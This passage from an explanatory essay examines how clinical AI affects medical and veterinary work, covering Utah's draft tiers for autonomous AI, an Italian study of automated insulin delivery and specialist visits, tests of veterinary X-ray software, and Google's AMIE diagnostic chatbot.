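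Other lawmakers want to let AI prescribe. The federal Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would allow this if both the state and the FDA authorised the software. The bill lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Texas and Wyoming, like Utah, are waiving some rules for AI companies.

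Utah now proposes to replace case-by-case waivers with a permanent law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft from November 24 that sorts clinical AI into three classes:

- **Assistive:** the system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides.
- **Directive:** the system acts before a provider reviews the case, under an approved written protocol.
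- **Integrated autonomous:** the system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

Under the draft, meaningful review would require a provider to evaluate each output for the individual patient before the patient receives it. A company could not call its product assistive just because a doctor signs batches of decisions without reading them. Such a company would be held responsible as a provider, with no protection from malpractice claims. The draft has no bill number yet, and the state is inviting comments before the 2027 session.

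One of Utah's longer-term ideas is to license AI much like a physician, after an FDA evaluation and a "digital residency" that the state would monitor. The AMA's November policy opposes this.

### What makes a task separable

Eye screening suits AI that works without a clinician because the software can look for a single disease, reject blurred photographs, and refer doubtful cases to an eye specialist, as IDx-DR does. Referral is the weakest step. In the trial with young people, more than a third of those with an abnormal result never saw a specialist.

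Like eye screening, prescription renewal involves a single decision, whether to continue the same drug at the same dose, but the right decision can depend on almost anything that has happened to the patient since her last visit. Doctronic can confirm who she is and what a pharmacy dispensed. It can't check whether she forgot to mention a fall or has undiagnosed kidney disease, so neither would prompt it to refer her to a clinician.

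Renewing a prescription is more like eye screening when the decision depends on a measurement. The state's memorandum would require current laboratory values and regular doctor visits for longer-term refills of the blood thinner apixaban. Such rules make the AI safer but bring back some of the appointments it was meant to spare patients.

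## Automated insulin delivery and the demand for specialists

Unlike Doctronic's software, which can renew a prescription but can't change the dose, automated insulin delivery changes the dose all day without a clinician approving each change. It is mainly for people with type 1 diabetes, who make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. They have to take insulin in amounts that vary with food, exercise and illness. Too little damages the eyes and kidneys over the years, and too much can make a person pass out.

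In automated insulin delivery, a sensor measures glucose, a pump delivers insulin, and an algorithm uses the readings to raise or lower the background insulin. Some systems also give a correction dose when glucose is high. Patients still decide how much insulin to take with meals, and they deal with alarms and faults. Without the algorithm, they would also adjust the background insulin themselves between appointments, following a plan that a specialist reviewed every few months.

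Specialists might see these patients less often because the software does some of the adjusting, and patients who feel protected by it may skip check-ups. But the system could also lead to more visits, because somebody has to train the patient, change the settings and interpret a new record of every glucose reading, insulin dose and decision by the algorithm. Economists would call the first effect displacement and the second reinstatement.

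### A formula for clinical work

Rashidi, Ugolini and Fiorentini (2026), in *Complements or Substitutes?*, put both possibilities into one formula for the change in clinical work, *M*:

Δ ln *M* = ln[(*N*₁ − *I*₁) / (*N*₀ − *I*₀)] + (1 − ε) Δ ln *c* − Δ ln *r*

In the first term, which covers the content of the work, *N* − *I* is the share of diabetes-management tasks that need a clinician, before (0) and after (1) the device arrives. Automation shrinks this share by raising *I*, and new tasks enlarge it by raising *N*.

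The second term is about scale. The cost *c* is the equipment and staff time needed to keep a patient's glucose at a given level. If *c* falls, doctors may aim for better control, and ε measures how strongly they respond. This works like elastic demand, except that doctors are changing their targets rather than patients reacting to a price. Italian guidelines, for example, recommend that patients spend at least 70% of their time within a target glucose range, which clinics can check with a continuous sensor.

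The last term, *r*, is the cost of clinicians' time. When it rises, clinics use less of that time. Rashidi and colleagues treat *r* as fixed in the short run.

Suppose 40% of the tasks need a clinician. The device cuts this to 30%, but new tasks raise it to 36%. That alone would reduce clinical work by 10%. Suppose also that good control becomes 20% cheaper. If ε is 0.5, doctors aim for only slightly better control, total spending on control falls, and clinical work falls by about 20% overall. If ε is 2, they aim for so much better control that clinical work rises by 12.5% overall. In either case, a 5% rise in the cost of clinicians' time would then reduce clinical work by roughly 5%.

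So the same device can reduce or increase the demand for specialists, depending on how ambitious their targets become. Rashidi and colleagues could measure only visits and tests, not ε or the share of tasks, so a rise in visits can't show whether the device created new tasks or doctors set more ambitious targets.

### Visits at four Italian clinics

Rashidi and colleagues studied 1,608 people with type 1 diabetes at four public clinics in the Romagna area of Italy. Of these, 283 received an automated system, nearly all of them after 2020. Doctors chose who got one and often picked patients whose glucose was poorly controlled, so a simple comparison with the other patients would be misleading.

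The researchers therefore matched adopters with patients of the same sex and a similar age and medical history who didn't yet have the device. They found matches for 181 adopters. They compared the two groups in each half-year before and after adoption, a method called an event study.

In the six months before adoption, 55.2% of adopters saw a diabetes specialist at least once. Rashidi and colleagues estimate that the device raised this probability by 16.3 percentage points after six months and by 39.3 points after two years. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 2 to 30 points and 12 to 67 points.

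Most of the larger figure comes from a projection of what would have happened without the device, so it doesn't mean that nearly 95% of adopters were seeing a specialist two years later. The table shows how much more likely adopters were than matched patients to see a specialist, measured relative to the half-year before adoption.

| Half-year | Measured difference (points) | Added by the projection | Estimated effect |
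|---|---|---|---|
| 4 before | 13.7 | | |
| 3 before | 9.4 | | |
| 2 before | 15.1 | | |
| 1 before | 0 (baseline) | | |
| Adoption | 1.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| 1 after | 5.6 | 10.7 | 16.3 |
| 2 after | 2.2 | 16.2 | 18.4 |
| 3 after | 4.5 | 21.6 | 26.1 |
| 4 after | 12.3 | 27.0 | 39.3 |

Before the device arrived, adopters' visits had been falling relative to those of the matched patients. The researchers assumed that without the device they would have kept falling at a constant rate of about 5.4 points every half-year. They counted the gap between this projected trend and the measured difference as the device's effect.

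By the fourth half-year after adoption, the line is 27 points below where it started. If the matched patients' visits had stayed level, only about 28% of adopters would have seen a specialist in that half-year without the device. Such a low share is hard to believe for patients whose doctors thought they needed closer glucose control.

The measured differences also look more like a sudden drop just before adoption than a steady decline. If that half-year was unusual, visits would have recovered even without adoption. If the baseline is instead the average of the three earlier half-years, adopters' visits were 7 to 12 points lower from adoption through the third half-year afterwards, and about the same in the fourth.

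Rashidi and colleagues acknowledge that a temporary dip would make their estimates too high. In their test, the finding of an average increase held only if the trend's slope changed by no more than about 1.5 to 2 points per half-year. Combining the adopters differently gave a rise of about 29 points instead of 39.3. Replacing the straight line with a curve gave effects too large to be possible.

They say their most robust conclusion is that the device did not reduce specialists' involvement. After two years, visits were no lower than at either baseline, which is fair evidence against a lasting fall but only weak evidence of a large rise.

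The gradual increase is also weak evidence for the researchers' model, which predicts one because clinicians would take time to learn how to use the new records. The projection adds a larger amount in each half-year, so even a flat series would appear to rise.

The study also recorded only whether a patient had any visit in a six-month period, which is a poor measure of how much work specialists did. It has no data on how long visits lasted or what they were for. Some may have been for paperwork or to renew the device, which would take up specialists' time without improving patients' health.

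### Free visits and salaried doctors

Patients in the study paid little or nothing for routine diabetes care, so an extra appointment mainly took up their time. Where patients pay for each visit, some would decline. The specialists were salaried and earned nothing more by seeing patients more often, whereas doctors paid per visit would have a reason to book more appointments. Results from one country with free or nearly free care and salaried doctors therefore aren't enough to predict even the direction of the change elsewhere.

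In Italy, the doctor who prescribes the device remains responsible for monitoring it. A health system that gave this job to the manufacturer or to specialist nurses might need fewer doctors' visits.

Salaries also affect who benefits from extra demand. If visits rise and the clinic doesn't hire anyone, its specialists have more work for the same pay and other patients wait longer. Patients with the device may still be better off. Rashidi and colleagues cite earlier studies that link it to better glucose control and fewer emergency visits and hospital stays, but can't say whether total spending falls.

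### Other devices that patients use at home

Rashidi and colleagues cite evidence from other devices that seems mixed. Zeltzer, Einav and colleagues (2023), in *Adoption and utilization of device-assisted telemedicine*, studied a device that lets patients examine their throat, ears, heart and lungs, among other things, at home during an online appointment. People who adopted it used 12% more primary care and more antibiotics than similar patients of the same virtual clinic. They used urgent, emergency and hospital care less, so total costs didn't rise.

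Glucose sensors seem to have had the opposite effect on visits. ACP (2021) describes a study, partly funded by the sensor maker Dexcom, of 41,753 insulin users with diabetes in northern California. Those who started using a continuous sensor had better glucose control and fewer emergency visits and hospital stays for low blood sugar. Rashidi and colleagues report that they also had fewer outpatient visits but more telephone contacts. A sensor supplies readings without adjusting insulin, so it may leave a specialist less to review than an automated system does.

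The two results conflict less than they seem to, because in both cases patients had more remote contact with clinicians. Zeltzer told The Jerusalem Post that the increase with the home device was mainly in digital visits (*New Israeli/American research supports benefit of remote medical services*). Rashidi and colleagues also cite a study of remote monitoring for two lung diseases, in which clinic visits held steady and remote consultations rose substantially. A fall in clinic visits is therefore poor evidence that doctors have less to do.

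Nurses' work did fall in *Effects of a Digital Decision Support System on Diabetes Management*, a home-care study of insulin software that began with only nine patients. Nurses' diabetes visits fell from 1.81 to 1.01 per patient per day, mostly because patients needed fewer glucose checks. If visits took as long as before, the service would need 79% more patients to keep its nurses as busy. Contacts with family doctors hardly changed, from 19 before the software to 16 after. The software removed a routine task that made up much of the nurses' diabetes work but little of the doctors'.

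### Adjusting insulin by voice

The voice-based insulin trial that the JAMA essay cites involved people with type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. Many people with the condition inject long-acting insulin once a day, and a clinician usually adjusts the dose at appointments three to six months apart.

In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 32 such patients at four Stanford clinics to the assistant or to usual care for eight weeks. For each patient in the AI group, a clinician chose a starting dose, a glucose target and a rule for changing the dose. Patients then spent about two minutes a day telling a smart speaker their glucose level and recent doses, and it told them how much to take next.

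| Outcome | Voice assistant | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients with glucose under control at eight weeks | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Dose changes per patient | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Visits to a diabetes clinician per patient | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Neither group had any severe episodes of low blood sugar, and the number of milder ones was almost the same (11 and 10).

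The trial is good evidence for adjusting doses frequently but poor evidence that AI makes better decisions than doctors. The program applied a rule that a clinician had approved, far more often than a clinic could. Medical Economics reports that the essay uses the trial to support its claim about LLMs, but the dosing program followed fixed rules and, in Nayak and colleagues' words, "was not designed to let the AI independently decide the dose titration".

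The number of visits was the same in both groups, so the assistant seems to have done work that clinicians had mostly not been doing. The trial was small, though, so the true difference could be almost one visit per patient in either direction. Eight weeks is also too short to find out whether patients need fewer appointments once their glucose is under control.

### Later insulin software

The closest successor is UpDoc, an app that the FDA cleared in December 2025. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc's maker calls it the first medical software with an LLM that talks to patients. According to the FDA clearance documents republished on Innolitics, UpDoc calculates doses only from the clinician's plan. The LLM doesn't choose them. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells them to get medical help.

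The FDA cleared UpDoc as equivalent to an older insulin calculator, after tests of the software and of whether people could use it safely. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* says "Not applicable" under "Clinical Studies". The clearance is therefore not evidence that the app improves glucose control as much as the voice assistant did, or that it changes the number of visits.

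Dexcom's Smart Basal, which the FDA cleared in November 2025, also recommends daily doses of long-acting insulin. In a study of an early version with 14 patients, clinicians checked every recommendation before passing it on. Innolitics' *Dexcom Smart Basal* reports that the clinicians accepted 387 of 401 recommendations unchanged. They changed 13 of the other 14 after an outage cut off the program's data, and the last one after a patient logged a dose twice and the program recommended no insulin.

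When the clinicians overruled the program, it was never because they disagreed with its judgment. They caught faulty data that could have been dangerous, but software can be designed to detect some of it, and Dexcom later changed the algorithm to handle such cases better. The version on sale sends the daily dose to the patient's phone. These results support letting clinicians set the plan and stop checking each dose, though 14 patients are too few to reveal rare errors.

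Other trials had mixed results. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control in Patients*, a trial of 149 adults with type 2 diabetes, an AI system controlled glucose no worse than senior specialists did. But the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that an AI calculator for mealtime doses in type 1 diabetes did no better than an ordinary one. Patients accepted 79% of the AI calculator's doses and 94% of the ordinary one's. Patients can overrule the software when no doctor is involved in each decision, and they may do so more often when its advice keeps changing.

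The FDA has also extended one automated insulin-dosing algorithm from type 1 diabetes to adults with type 2, a far larger group. Nayak and colleagues report that 33 million US adults have type 2 diabetes, nearly a quarter of them with poor glucose control. If a million of them got the device and the 12.3-point rise measured in Italy held for them, clinics would have to see about 123,000 more patients every six months.

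## Software that reads animal X-rays, and the market for vets

The FDA reviewed the insulin programs before patients could use them, but software that reads animal X-rays can go on sale in the US without FDA review. The agency has no legal power to require review of veterinary devices before sale and can act only once a product is on the market. *Regulatory Considerations of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Medicine* (2025), a paper from the association of state boards that license vets (AAVSB), adds that an FDA review of software for people doesn't cover its use in animals.

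Pet owners also pay for most of their animals' care, so they may turn down a second opinion that a human patient's insurer would cover. Specialists are scarce too. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* (Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the American and European colleges of veterinary radiology have fewer than 2,000 members to serve both continents. General vets therefore read most X-rays themselves. If a vet is unsure and the owner will pay, she can send the images to a radiologist at a remote reading service.

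A vet can get another opinion on an animal's X-rays by uploading them to software that returns a list of findings, each marked normal or abnormal. Ndiaye and colleagues report that SignalRAY, a program from the Texas company SignalPET, was reading about 50,000 images a week for more than 2,300 clinics. Roughly 5% of US practices used it.

### SignalRAY against 11 radiologists

Ndiaye and colleagues took 50 X-ray studies from one hospital's archive, 40 of dogs and 10 of cats. A study is the set of images from one examination. Eleven board-certified radiologists each reported on about 25 of the studies, and the July 2022 version of the SignalRAY software read all 50. The radiologists knew each animal's age, breed and brief history, while the software had only the images.

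The readers' reports yielded 16,434 findings, such as whether a joint was aligned or a lung contained a nodule. The researchers counted the majority view of all the readers, including the software, as correct. By that standard, 16% of the findings were abnormal. The table applies the published rates to 1,000 findings, 160 of them abnormal.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Abnormalities missed | Specificity | False alarms |
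|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignalRAY | 68.8% | 50 | 94.4% | 47 |
| Median radiologist | Over 80% | Fewer than 32 | 88.3% | 98 |
| Best radiologist on each measure | 92% | 13 | 93.6% | 54 |

The software was correct about 90% of the time, which was statistically no worse than the best radiologist. But calling everything normal would have been correct 84% of the time. Nine of the 11 radiologists found significantly more of the abnormalities than the software did, and 10 raised significantly more false alarms.

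When the software flags an abnormality, a vet has more reason to trust it than to trust a radiologist with the median sensitivity and specificity, but less reason when it labels a finding normal. About 70% of the findings it flagged would be abnormal, compared with just under 60% for the radiologist. It would label 843 of the 1,000 findings normal, and 50 of those (5.9%) would be abnormal, compared with about 4% for the radiologist. For a vet deciding whether to trust a result, this is closer to the reverse of Ndiaye and colleagues' conclusion that the software is better at confirming normality than at detecting abnormalities.

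The results don't strongly support the researchers' further suggestion that software could screen the straightforward X-rays and leave the harder ones to radiologists. On findings where the readers mostly agreed, the software caught 57.8% of abnormalities, fewer than any radiologist who could be compared with it. On the most disputed findings it caught 44.4%. The overall figure of 68.8% is higher because it includes findings on which every reader agreed, so every reader counted as right.

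The researchers had predicted that people would handle ambiguity better than the software, but the software got 70.1% of the disputed findings right and the median radiologist got 65.0%.

### The critique

In a commentary with the same title as the study, Joslyn and colleagues (2025) object that the software's own readings helped determine which answers the researchers counted as correct. For example, if six radiologists split three to three over a shadow, the software's reading breaks the tie and is then counted as correct.

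This is a flaw, but each radiologist also voted on the findings used to judge her, so the bias raised every reader's score. Judging each reader against only the other readers' votes would have been fairer. The larger problem is that the researchers didn't check the consensus against surgery, laboratory results or what later happened to the animals.

The way the researchers counted findings may have put the radiologists at a disadvantage. If one reader mentioned a harmless oddity and another left it out, the second was counted as having called it normal. Radiologists who differed only over whether something trivial was worth mentioning could therefore be marked as having raised false alarms or missed findings. SignalPET, which helped pay for the study, converted the radiologists' written reports into its software's codes. Ndiaye and colleagues state that the company had no role in the design,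 analysis or writing, but the conversion helped determine what counted as a mistake.

Joslyn and colleagues also criticise the statistical test for assuming that every finding is independent. Findings from the same dog or by the same radiologist are related, so the 16,434 findings from 50 X-ray studies contain much less information than the same number of independent findings would. The software's tie with the best radiologist is especially uncertain, because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

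The images came from a single institution, probably a teaching hospital that takes better X-rays than most general practices. The software might do worse on blurred X-rays, such as those of a struggling cat.

Ndiaye and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. They had already acknowledged in their paper that the sample was small and that the consensus may sometimes be wrong, especially in ambiguous cases. The study is still fair evidence that the 2022 software raised fewer false alarms than most radiologists and missed more abnormalities, but it is poor evidence that the software was as good as the best radiologists.

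### Newer tests

Joslyn also took part in a newer test that used X-rays from general practices. Ma, Faulkner and colleagues (2026), in *Pilot study*, submitted abdominal X-rays from 53 dogs to six commercial products between September and December 2024. Surgery, post-mortem examination, other scans, cell samples or the response to treatment had confirmed each dog's diagnosis.

The products often missed blockages of the small bowel, which can kill a dog within days. The best product detected 69% of them and the worst 23%. Across all types of finding, the products detected 28% to 78% of abnormalities, and only 25% to 54% of the abnormalities they reported were real. Ma and colleagues concluded that none of the six appeared suitable for clinical use in its current form.

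The products correctly classified 70% to 90% of the dogs as ill or healthy. A program that called every dog ill would have scored 96%, because 51 of the 53 dogs were ill. Two healthy dogs are also too few to reliably estimate how often the products would call a healthy dog ill.

Because these results compare the software with confirmed diagnoses, they are better evidence than a comparison with a consensus of readers. But the sample was small, and the products have had two years of updates since. Neither study compared the software with general vets, who also miss some blockages and are the relevant comparison for most X-rays. Software that is much worse than a radiologist could still improve on the reading the animal would otherwise get.

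Software tends to do better when it looks for one thing. Vetology, a San Diego company that sells such programs, cites a Tufts University study in which its software detected 90.2% of cases of fluid around the lungs in dogs. *Deep learning for diagnostic and clinical decision support in companion animals*, a review of published systems, found reported accuracies of up to 99% on yes-or-no questions. It also found that researchers had seldom tested the systems on outside data or in everyday practice.

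Buyers can learn little about veterinary AI products from what the companies publish. Brundage (2026), in *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure*, scored the public documents of 71 products on 25 items, such as the number of training images and the known ways the product fails. The average product disclosed 6.4% of the items, and 45 products disclosed none. Makers of imaging software disclosed more than makers of software that writes notes, but only seven of the 19 imaging products came with published or internal evidence that they worked.

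Brundage counted only what a vet could read without contacting the company, so a low score doesn't mean that a product is inaccurate. Some makers may disclose more during a sale. His audit used web pages saved in November 2025, before Vetology (2026) announced in January that it had released performance figures for all of its more than 89 classifiers, each of which looks for a particular finding. Vetology also invited independent studies. These are the company's own figures, but outsiders can now check them.

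### Whose work the software takes

Software that reads an X-ray takes no work from a specialist if nobody would have paid one to read it. If a limping dog's owner can't afford a radiologist's report, the vet would have read the X-ray alone. When she reads it with the software's list beside her, the software is assisting her, by the definitions used so far. But if she would otherwise have sent the images to a remote reading service, the software has replaced a radiologist for that dog.

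The studies in Ndiaye and colleagues' sample averaged 5.6 images each. At that rate, SignalRAY's 50,000 images a week amount to roughly 8,900 studies, or four to five for each radiologist in Europe and North America. If general practices take only three images per study, the figure is about eight per radiologist. Radiologists could have lost that much work to the program only if vets would otherwise have sent them every study. If vets would have sent one in ten, each radiologist lost less than one study a week.

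Software can also create work for radiologists. Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 X-ray studies a year and sends 100 to a remote service. After it buys the software, it sends only 60 of those 100. But in the other 900, the software sometimes flags something the vet hadn't noticed and can't explain. If she sends 5% of those 900 as a result, radiologists gain 45 studies and lose 40. This is plausible because specialists now see so few of the X-rays that receiving a small share of the rest can offset losing a large share of the ones they see. No one seems to have measured either share.

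Owners pay for those extra referrals, and some will follow false alarms, so more work for radiologists does not prove that animals are getting better care.

Remote reading services also use the software. *Veterinary Teleradiology Reporting Times*, Vetology's study of one such service, found that AI drafts cut radiologists' average reporting time by 24%, with a range of 11% to 33%. Under the formula used earlier, the service would need 32% more studies to keep its radiologists as busy. Vetology stands to gain from this result, and it studied only one service. But this kind of assistive tool could reduce the need for radiologists more than software in general practices does, because it saves time on studies that radiologists already read.

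Some companies sell X-ray readings by both software and specialists, which gives them a reason to distinguish between the two. Antech, which employs radiologists and sells a program called RapidRead, tells vets in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Veterinary Radiology* that the program is "not a mechanical radiologist" and can detect only a limited list of abnormalities. According to VetSurgeon's *Teleradiology provider calls for stringent self regulation of diagnostic imaging AI*, the owners of VetCT, another remote service, welcome well-tested AI because there is a "limited pool of veterinary radiologists" and a growing need for them, but want AI companies to hold themselves to strict standards.

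If specialists are as scarce as VetCT's owners say, they can keep their jobs for some time even if software takes over routine X-rays. They also read CT and MRI scans, which general vets are less able to interpret.

### Whether clinics will employ fewer vets

General vets have more to fear from a change in who does their work. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, vets earned a median of about $125,000 in May 2024, while veterinary technicians, who nurse animals, take X-rays and run tests, earned about $46,000. The bureau expected the number of vets to grow by about 10% between 2024 and 2034 and the number of technicians by about 9%, compared with 3% for all occupations. This projected growth suggests strong demand but doesn't prove a shortage.

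The vet and columnist Patty Khuly expects employers to act on that difference in pay. In *'How' (not 'will') AI replaces veterinarians*, she predicts that AI will reduce the number of vets needed per patient. The companies that own many US practices would then employ fewer vets, mostly to supervise and talk to animal owners, while technicians would do more of the clinical work without a matching rise in pay. She asks whether technicians with AI could one day run urgent care clinics as well as a team led by a vet on site.

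Khuly gives no employment figures, and she admits that a technician with every current AI tool would usually fall short of an average vet. But she is right about the incentive. By the bureau's figures, one vet's salary would pay for nearly three technicians. If AI cut the vet time needed per patient by about 9% more than the bureau allowed for, the projected ten-year growth in vets' jobs would disappear, unless lower prices brought in more animals.

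Khuly describes a growing affordability crisis, and pet owners who now skip visits because of the price might return if it fell. That would be good for their animals whether or not it kept every vet employed. But prices would not fall if practice owners kept the saving, as Khuly expects them to. She advises vets to ally with technicians instead of treating them as rivals, and perhaps to unionise.

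Most states and provinces in North America let only licensed vets practise veterinary medicine, and the AAVSB paper suggests that using AI to replace a vet's judgment could count as unlicensed practice. A veterinary chain therefore can't leave diagnosis entirely to a technician and a program. It could still have one vet approve the work of several technicians, because these laws, like the rules that protect radiologists in human medicine, don't limit how many cases one person can approve in a day.

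In *The Adoption Paradox*, Li and Lai (2025) compared views of AI in a 2024 survey of 3,968 people in veterinary work in the US and Canada with those in their own 2025 survey of 455 in China.

| | US and Canada | China |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents who were vets | 24.3% | 81.5% |
| Had used AI at work | 39.2% | 71.0% |
| Used AI for imaging | 39.0% | 24.8% |
| Used AI for diagnosis | 34.1% | 50.1% |
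| Named fear of job loss as a barrier | 36.1% | 20.9% |

The two columns aren't closely comparable. Most of the North American respondents were technicians, students, managers or receptionists, so the 36.1% who named job loss may have been thinking of those jobs rather than vets'. That survey also recruited partly through a software company, so it probably attracted keen users of technology.

The share of respondents using AI for imaging is also unclear. The American Animal Hospital Association's *AI radiology tools in vet med* presents imaging as a leading use among the 39.2% who use AI. If the 39.0% figure for imaging is a share of those users, only about 15% of all respondents used AI for imaging.

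Li and Lai think Chinese vets make more use of AI for diagnosis because many have less initial training and fewer specialists to consult. Two-thirds of the Chinese respondents said they used DeepSeek, a general chatbot. This suggests that vets will use AI for clinical decisions where expert help is scarce, even without products made for veterinary work.

Other speakers and writers in the profession are more confident than Khuly. At a conference held by the pet food company Royal Canin, the technology founder Noelia Amoedo said that a system trained on millions of Labradors might be better than a vet at diagnosing a common illness (Imrie, 2026). But the vet can feel this Labrador's belly and smell its breath, and may be reminded of a collie she treated years ago. The vet Justine Lee told the same audience that vets and AI "get better outcomes together".

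Neither Lee nor Amoedo offered a measurement, and Lee's claim needs one because doctors with AI often do no better than AI alone. Amoedo's argument is a good one for vets who are in the room with the dog, but it gives little support to radiologists at a remote service because they, like the software, can't smell the dog's breath.

### Three sets of rules

The American College of Veterinary Radiology (ACVR) and its European counterpart set out a joint position in ACVR's *Artificial Intelligence*. They want a qualified veterinary professional involved whenever someone uses AI, and consider board-certified radiologists best suited to judge imaging software's output. They also say that vets should not use systems whose makers don't disclose how they were built and tested, and that no commercial imaging product meets their standards.

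If clinics followed this advice literally, thousands would have to stop using software they already have. The colleges have a financial interest in the matter because they represent specialists who compete with that software. But Brundage's audit and the test by Ma and colleagues support their complaint that evidence is missing.

The state boards' paper is more permissive. It accepts that vets will use the software and holds them responsible for the results. It rates AI radiology as medium risk if a vet reviews the output and high risk if nobody does. In June 2026, the Veterinary AI Transparency Alliance's *AI Provider Information Framework for Veterinary Practice* added a third approach, which puts more of the responsibility on the software's makers. The framework is a draft proposal for good practice and is not binding, although the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons, which regulates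 UK vets, hosts it on its website.

| | Radiology colleges | US state boards' paper | Transparency framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should check the output | A veterinary professional, ideally a radiologist | The treating vet, with an expert available for doubtful results | A vet who is competent to challenge it, if it leads towards a diagnosis |
| What the maker should disclose | Methods, training data and test data | Performance and training data | Sensitivity, specificity, predictive values, known failures and changes after updates |
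| Owner's consent | Not covered | Written, every time AI contributes to a decision | For the practice to decide, using information from the maker |

Vets can't currently follow all of the state boards' advice. In their paper, the boards advise vets to avoid products without performance data, but acknowledge that makers don't usually report such data. They also advise vets to tell owners how the software was trained before asking for written consent. Only one of the 71 vendors Brundage examined disclosed either the species, breed, age and sex of the animals in its training data or how well its product worked in different groups. Ryan Appleby, a radiologist who chaired the two colleges' joint AI committee, told AAHA that some people, including him, think informed consent is impossible under these conditions.

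The state boards also want the vet to offer an alternative without AI for each decision. She can do this easily if she reads the X-ray herself, but it is harder when a specialist has to read it for a fee.

The framework's requirement for predictive values is especially useful because accuracy figures alone can be misleading. A product tested on mostly healthy animals can have high accuracy and still miss many of the sick ones, as SignalRAY did in the 2022 test. The framework would also require makers to report how updates affect performance. SignalRAY's makers update it continually without version numbers, so a clinic can't tell whether it is using the version that was tested.

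### Whether a general vet can supervise software that reads better than she does

All three sets of rules rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Joslyn and colleagues point out that a general vet may lack the training to catch them. Similarly, the state boards say that a general vet who hasn't learned to interpret MRI scans shouldn't rely on AI to interpret them.

The software is most useful to vets who read X-rays poorly, but they are also the least able to correct it. If only a radiologist were competent to challenge the output, every X-ray would need a radiologist, and vets use the software because radiologists are scarce.

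A vet can sometimes spot the software's mistakes even if she reads X-rays no better than it does, because she also has the animal's history and her own examination to go on. Suppose a dog has been vomiting for two days, and from its history and a tender belly she puts the chance of a blocked bowel at 30%. The software finds no blockage. Assume it correctly clears 90% of dogs without one. If it catches 69% of blockages, like the best product in the test by Ma and colleagues, the chance that the dog has one is still 13%. If it catches 23%, like the worst, the chance is 27%, barely below her original estimate.

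In either case she should probably order an ultrasound or repeat the X-ray, even if she can't see anything wrong in the image. In terms of the override formula, she can correct some of the software's errors without overturning many right answers, because she acts only when the result conflicts with the animal's condition. She needs to know whether the product catches 69% or 23% of blockages. Without that figure, she may treat the all-clear as final, which is how automation bias would harm the dog.

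A vet is less able to catch the software's mistakes when the animal gives her no such clue. Before removing a tumour, she may X-ray the chest to look for signs that cancer has spread to the lungs. A dog with one small nodule may breathe normally, so she could not tell from its history or an examination that the software had missed the nodule. If she reads chest X-rays less well than the software, she will correct few of its errors and may overrule it when it is right.

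In a skin cancer experiment cited by Ndiaye and colleagues, good AI advice helped the least experienced doctors most, but faulty advice misled even the experts. This suggests that a general vet could gain a great deal from an accurate program but have little protection from a bad one.

A radiologist's report is the more useful check for the chest X-ray, if the owner can afford it. If not, the vet can read the image before she looks at the software's result, and investigate further if the two differ.

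## Which clinical tasks still need a person

A vet still has to feel a dog's belly because no software can do it. Clinicians keep other tasks because rules forbid software from doing them, or because patients would rather deal with a person. The reason affects how long a task will stay with clinicians, because software can improve, a legislature can repeal a rule, and patients may change their minds once they have tried the software.

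In 2025 Google built a version of its medical chatbot, AMIE, that interviews patients but can't give them individual advice. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, explain that a licensed professional must approve diagnoses and treatment plans because these are regulated activities. Google had already shown that the unrestricted chatbot could diagnose patients played by actors more accurately than doctors could, so in this design a doctor gives the advice mainly because regulations require it.

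Studies that rate tasks can blur this distinction. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two language models judge how much of 18,796 work tasks an AI agent could take over and identify the obstacles. For professionals of all kinds, the most common obstacle was access to systems, data or places, which the models flagged in 64% of the work. They flagged a need for personal trust in 50% and legal accountability in 45%, and many tasks had several obstacles. Weighted by employment, tasks that an agent could do from start to finish made up only 2.5% of the world's working time.

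The models were supposed to judge what is technically possible, regardless of what the law allows. But one of the paper's examples is a radiology report, classed as not fully delegable because a licensed radiologist must read the images and sign. A low score can therefore reflect a legal requirement rather than a weakness in the software.

### Taking a history and showing empathy

Doctors who expect AI to get better at diagnosis often say that patients will still need them for conversation. "Internal medicine is a people-facing specialty," the internist Jeffrey Linder told The New York Times (Kolata, 2026, *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*). The most direct test of that claim is the evaluation of Google's chatbot, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), because its developers had people rate how it talks to patients as well as what it concludes.

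*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI system AMIE with 20 primary care doctors in 159 simulated consultations. Trained actors played the patients and typed to either AMIE or a doctor without knowing which. The actors rated AMIE higher on 25 of 26 measures, and specialists who read the conversations rated it higher on 30 of 32. *Human-Computer Interaction*, a review of AI and communication in healthcare, gives figures from an earlier version of the study with 149 cases. In that version, AMIE received a favourable rating for building rapport in 80% of consultations, compared with 50% for the doctors.

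The comparison in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they rarely consult by typed chat and couldn't use their voices or faces. The paper's supplement adds that actors may describe symptoms more clearly than sick people do. Illness could also affect whether someone feels a doctor put them at ease, though it should have less effect on whether they find the doctor polite.

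AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the doctors because it interpreted the facts better, not because it asked better questions. When Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the doctors' conversations, its diagnoses were about as accurate as those it based on its own, so the doctors had drawn out the necessary facts. On this evidence, AI had matched doctors at taking a history by text but had not surpassed them.

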